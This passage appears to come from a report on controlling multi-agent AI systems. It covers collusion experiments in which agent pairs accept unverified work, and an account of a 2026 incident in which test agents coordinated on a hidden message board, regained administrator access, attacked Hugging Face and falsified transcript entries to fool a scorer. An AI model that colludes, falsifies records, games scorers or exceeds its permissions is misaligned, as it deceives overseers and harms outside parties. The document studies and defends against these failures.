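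The assessor should report false alarms separately for each kind of harmless run, because a low overall rate can hide frequent alarms about agents that refuse to collude or about honest private conversations. Supporting a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 harmless runs with no alarms, because a monitor with a 1 per cent rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of raising none in that many runs. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 harmless runs with no alarms.

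## Stopping a failure and putting the system back to work

When an alarm turns out to be real, the operator has to stop the damage without destroying the evidence of its cause. Erasing the agents' memories, for example, can end collusion but also deletes the record of how it began. The response therefore works best in this order:

1. Halt actions that nobody can undo. In a trading system, these are new orders and transfers of money.
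2. Copy the records to storage that the agents cannot change. This includes their messages, memories, instructions and inputs, as well as the broker's record of trades.
3. Isolate the suspects by closing their channels and cancelling their access to accounts and tools.
4. Remove the cause, such as a poisoned feed, a tampered instruction or a reward that favours collusion.
5. Test the repaired system with planted faulty work, mixed with sound work.
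6. Restart in stages, first with simulated orders and then with small real ones.

A firm that halts its trading system can lose money as prices move, so a person needs to be able to sell its holdings by hand while the system is down. The operator also has to start isolating agents before knowing which one caused the failure, because replaying a decision takes time. Some of the isolated agents will have played no part in the failure and may hold useful evidence, so their memories should stay intact until someone has copied them.

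### Collusion that outlasts its reward

Cahyono used the mutual-checking task described earlier to test what ends collusion once it has formed. Each pair worked until both agents had accepted unverified work in two episodes. Cahyono saved the pair's history at that point and resumed from it several times, making a different change each time. There were 15 histories for each of three models. The table shows the share of later episodes in which both agents accepted unverified work.

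| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, with a notice to the agents | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty without explanation | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| New partner for one agent, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
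| New partner for one agent, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| Both memories erased, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward made little difference, even when the agents received notice that it had stopped. GPT-6-Luna's collusion rate fell to 56 per cent, but only eight of its 15 pairs colluded less, which could be due to chance. The reward and feedback that started the collusion were therefore not needed to sustain it.

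The penalty took 10 points from an agent each time it accepted work without the complete log. It had no significant effect when the agents saw only a lower reward. But this is weak evidence against penalties in general, because agents still earned more by colluding. If 87 per cent of the work is sound, as in Luo and colleagues' runs, two agents that both accept earn an average of 7.4 points each after the penalty, compared with 2.6 each if both reject. Each agent could earn slightly more by rejecting while its partner accepted, so the two were in much the same position as members of a cartel. The agents also had only four episodes to react.

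Adding a message that named the violation lowered the violation rate in all 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs. The other two models mostly continued the violation. An operator can't assume a warning that works on one model will work on another.

### What a new partner changes

Once the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended the pair's collusion, but only because the newcomer refused to take part. The newcomers never accepted unverified work, while the remaining agents still did so in 73 per cent of their verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99 per cent with DeepSeek and 56 per cent with Gemini. Telling the remaining GPT-6-Luna agents that they had a new partner left their rate at 73 per cent. An operator who measured only joint acceptance would have concluded that the replacement had worked.

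When the reward continued, the newcomers learned to accept as well. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, all 15 DeepSeek runs and 13 of 15 Gemini runs. When the newcomer was built on a different model, 69 of 90 pairs still colluded again. Only 38 of 90 mixed pairs colluded when both agents were new, so the remaining colluder seems to have made collusion more likely.

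None of the pairs with a same-model newcomer colluded in the first episode after the replacement, because the newcomer always began by rejecting. A restart test lasting one episode would therefore have passed all of these pairs.

### Erasing some of the memory

Cahyono also tried erasing only part of the memory, which would let agents keep some of what they had learned about their work.

| Erased from both memories, reward stops | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
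|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given with verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Collusion continued in eight of the nine partial erasures. The private notes mattered least, although in the original experiment agents had usually written a note loosening the rule before they first broke it. The notes may help collusion start, but agents evidently don't need them to keep colluding.

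In a smaller test with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, each agent could remember only its most recent episodes. With a memory of two episodes, collusion ended as soon as the reward stopped. With a memory of five, it faded as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory, and from the fifth episode on, no agent accepted unverified work. A short memory might limit how long such habits last, though nobody has tested this with the other models.

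These agents kept their entire history as text. Many deployed agents instead store summaries or look up old records, and a habit of colluding could survive in any copy the operator forgets to erase.

### Repairing the cause

Cahyono's last change let the agents send complete logs, which made honest checking possible. It did not require a monitor to catch the colluding agents first. Those agents kept their memories but accepted only two of the 135 planted faults, both in the Gemini runs.

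This result rests on only 45 faulty answers per model, so even a model that accepted none of them could have a true acceptance rate of about 6 per cent. The measure also counts only faulty work, so an agent that rejected everything would get a perfect score. A restart test therefore needs to include sound work too, and the operator needs to count both the faults that the agents accept and the good work that they reject.

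The study uses one kind of game, mostly with code tasks, and includes only pairs that started colluding fairly quickly. After a notice that the reward had stopped, five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes, unlike the pairs given code tasks. An operator should therefore try a notice, which takes almost no effort, but should not rely on it.

Asking agents directly may also help. In another small test, an auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether they had received their partner's complete log. A false yes would have protected the partner from losing points. The colluding agents had accepted 50 of 60 pieces of work without the log, but they answered the auditor truthfully all 60 times. These agents were not hiding their habit of accepting work without the log, and agents with a secret goal might answer differently.

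### Choosing between replacement, reset and repair

The results favour repairing the cause first and then resetting the memory of every agent that took part. A reset alone may not last, because pairs with fresh memories started colluding again when the reward continued. Repair alone worked in Cahyono's game, but the experimenter had built in the cause and knew exactly what it was. An operator who is less certain of the cause has good reason to do both.

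The right combination depends on the failure. The table extends the argument to cases that Cahyono did not test.

| Failure | Repair | What else needs cleaning |
|---|---|---|
| False story in a news feed | Correct or disconnect the source | Memories, summaries and running averages that contain the story |
| Tampered instructions | Restore a trusted copy and close the access that allowed the change | Reports that other agents wrote after reading the tampered agent's messages |
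| Reward or rule that favours collusion | Change the reward or rule | The memories of all the colluding agents, on the same occasion |
| Harmful goal learned in training | Replace the model | Other copies of the same model, and models trained from it |

Replacing an agent makes sense when the fault is inside the agent or its model. It is a poor first response to a false news story, because the new analyst agent will read the same feed. Cleaning stored data also matters. In Rizvani and colleagues' trading system, one day's altered headlines stayed in a seven-day average, so correcting the feed would not have removed their effect immediately.

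### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and each was supposed to work alone. They broke their operator's rules by coordinating over a channel that nobody had meant to provide, though they did not share a decision loop. OpenAI had several chances to stop them.

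The fullest independent account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Around 95 per cent of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had not intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

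The coordination began two months earlier, according to the technical report that OpenAI published on the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | During training, agents start leaving each other notes in a shared software store |
| About 26 May | An internal team sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the board, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
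| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI takes the store offline and preserves its contents |
| 6 July | OpenAI switches to a fresh store, which erases the board |
| 7 July | Testing resumes |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and starts to contain them |

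### Why the board came back

On 5 July, OpenAI preserved the evidence before replacing the system. It also removed a shared password and blocked the weakness that agents had used. But the conditions that had led agents to look for help remained. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks are impossible to solve as intended, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents at once. The permissions the agents needed for ordinary work also let them leave messages.

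The models may also have kept a habit from the old board after it was erased. OpenAI notes that the agents that created the new board had been trained while the old one was in use. This resembles the colluder that kept its habit after losing its partner, except that this habit would be in the model's weights, so erasing messages would not remove it. The explanation is plausible but unproven. Wijk and colleagues found that the agent behind the main July board worked out the idea while stuck on an impossible task, and did not know about a smaller board that others had started five hours earlier.

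In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it. But OpenAI's report suggests that its responders had found the board on 27 June, and that the leaders in charge of incident response did not know about it, or did not understand its importance, when testing resumed. The test might have stayed closed if there had been a written handover listing every unapproved channel, or a small trial run in which someone checked for messages between agents that were meant to be isolated.

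On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model found files from the earlier activity in shared storage and used them to regain administrator access. Cleanup therefore has to include anything the agents stored outside their own memories.

### What the agents wrote about their peers

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of 533 agents active on the board during the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, most of them quickly.

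Wijk and colleagues had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, while 21 mentioned helping peers or the group, so their peers' example was probably not the main reason they joined. The investigators did not check these labels closely. They also found agents that gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments for the others, sometimes under pressure from agents acting as recruiters.

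A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none of these agents did so. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. A few posted their concerns on the message board instead. One agent refused to join the attack, and another talked a colleague out of emailing a stranger for access to data, but no objection reached anyone who could stop the test.

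An operator could give every agent a simple way to report a problem and mention it in the agents' instructions. Nobody knows whether that would have helped here. The operator can test this in a particular system by planting an obvious breach and counting the reports.

### The monitoring that was off, and the alarms that worked

OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity, because the test was meant to measure the models' full abilities. The agents also ran without the automatic review that OpenAI uses in its products. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the activity as unsafe. The independent investigators did not assess that claim, because their remit did not include the effectiveness of safeguards.

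Other security monitoring was still running and raised alarms on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July. The first came two weeks before the break-in. Better detection might have helped, but on that occasion people had both the alarm and the evidence of coordination, and they let the test continue.

The attack then slowed for a reason nobody has established. Early on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

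Containment took longer still. On 20 July, OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas used for the board and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down everything running on the family of research models involved, but it found another copy in use on 29 July. Before an incident, an operator needs a current list of where each model is running, because the models aren't fully isolated until every copy has stopped. OpenAI now approves restarts one workload at a time, with limited network access and added monitoring.

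### Records that the agents could falsify

At least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained falsified entries. These entries showed a command that had not run as written, or a result the command had not produced. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer that they believed would read their transcripts, but OpenAI was not using one.

All the falsified entries that the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The investigators could not rule out subtler ones, which would be designed to be harder to find. Their early search for deception had missed the falsification, which they discovered only on their last visit. They found no sign that agents had doctored their written reasoning, which often described the tampering openly.

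Agents also edited the log files they could reach. This did not affect the transcripts, because OpenAI recorded those separately. But separate storage did not prevent the falsified entries, because the information was already false when the system recorded it. The operator therefore has to protect the record from later changes and also compare it with an outside source, such as the broker's records, which would show whether an order that a transcript lists as cancelled went through.

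Wijk and colleagues picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They found it for 93 and identified the likely agent for six more. This is good evidence that few of the agents involved were missing from the transcripts, though it can't show that every entry was true. The transcripts also didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators had to estimate the times. Recording the time of every action would make an inquiry into a trading system much easier.

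### Limits of the inquiry

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, from 26 June to 13 July, and almost all their material dated from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the coordination in May or the company's own response, so OpenAI is the only source for both. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the published findings, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they note.

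The transcripts available on the second visit covered about 30 per cent of the relevant activity, while those available on the third covered just over 90 per cent. An inquiry that ended after the second visit would have missed the falsified entries.

Three people had far too much material to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They sometimes took a while to notice its mistakes, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They did not catch it lying, but were not confident that they would have. The basic counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable because they can be compared across two sets of records, but the classifications of motive are much less reliable.

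Anderson recommends that monitors use a different model from the agents they watch, ideally one from another company. The same advice applies to an investigation. A second model could at least repeat the analysis on a sample, and people could read the cases where the two models disagree.

### Whether safe agents make a safe group

Anderson concludes from this and two other incidents that safety often fails to carry over from individuals to groups. A group may lack a property that all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, or gain an ability that none of them has. In one of the other incidents, a hacking group split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents, exploiting the weakness that Hagag and colleagues describe.

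The Hugging Face case supports the claim that agents can do more together than alone. Wijk and colleagues believe the agents together reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably would not have reached by itself. The experimental evidence is less clear. Anderson cites results from Anthropic in which coordinated groups found about as many software weaknesses as separate agents that processed the same amount of text.

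The case is weaker evidence that contact with each other made safe agents unsafe. Anderson points out that the agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, which may have made them easier to influence. A fairer test would run the same model on the same tasks with and without the board and count how many agents in each group attacked an outside system.

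The case was unusual in other ways. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and had switched off important safeguards. Many tasks were impossible, and some agents could run for days. Anderson wrote before the independent findings came out and calls some of these conclusions speculative. A trading team of seven agents with solvable tasks differs in nearly all these respects, so its operator can't use the incident to estimate how likely collusion is, but can use it to identify conditions to avoid.

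### Who should be able to stop the system

Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government sorts systems of agents into three tiers according to who governs them. It makes no policy recommendations, but its definitions help to show whose order would stop a system. The last column below lists whose order that would be for each tier, as inferred from those definitions.

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What one organisation can stop |
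|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs them all | The whole system |
| Federated governance | Several organisations share an environment under agreed rules | Its own agents, and others only if the rules allow it |
| Open environment | No central authority | Its own agents, and other agents' access to its systems |

OpenAI governed all the agents in its test and could have stopped them at any time, but the people there who knew about the board on 27 June did not do so. Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, which it did a week before OpenAI understood what had happened.

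Within a single firm, the power to halt the system should go to someone on duty who can use it without asking permission and whose own results do not depend on keeping the system running. In a trading firm, that rules out the head of the trading desk. The firm should also list in advance the findings that require a halt, so that the person on duty does not have to judge their importance alone. The list should include any unapproved communication channel between agents that are meant to be separate.

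People may still be too slow to stop a failure. Reid and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which found that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents fail. The program that enforces the trading limits can halt all orders immediately, and a person can then decide what happens next. A second person who has seen the results of the planted tests should have to approve the restart.

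Agents may ask for a halt, but they should not be able to cancel one or approve a restart. The agents on the message board had their own system of holds and vetoes, and it sometimes worked. But one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan and went ahead when none answered. Another accidentally posted under a different agent's name and set off an unwanted action. A restart should therefore need explicit approval through a channel the agents cannot write to.

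When several firms share an environment, their agreement has to specify who may suspend another firm's agents, how quickly, and who keeps the records. It should also name a person to call at each firm. OpenAI and Hugging Face did not realise that they might be investigating the same incident until 20 July, a week after the attack had ended, when they compared the stolen credentials each had found.
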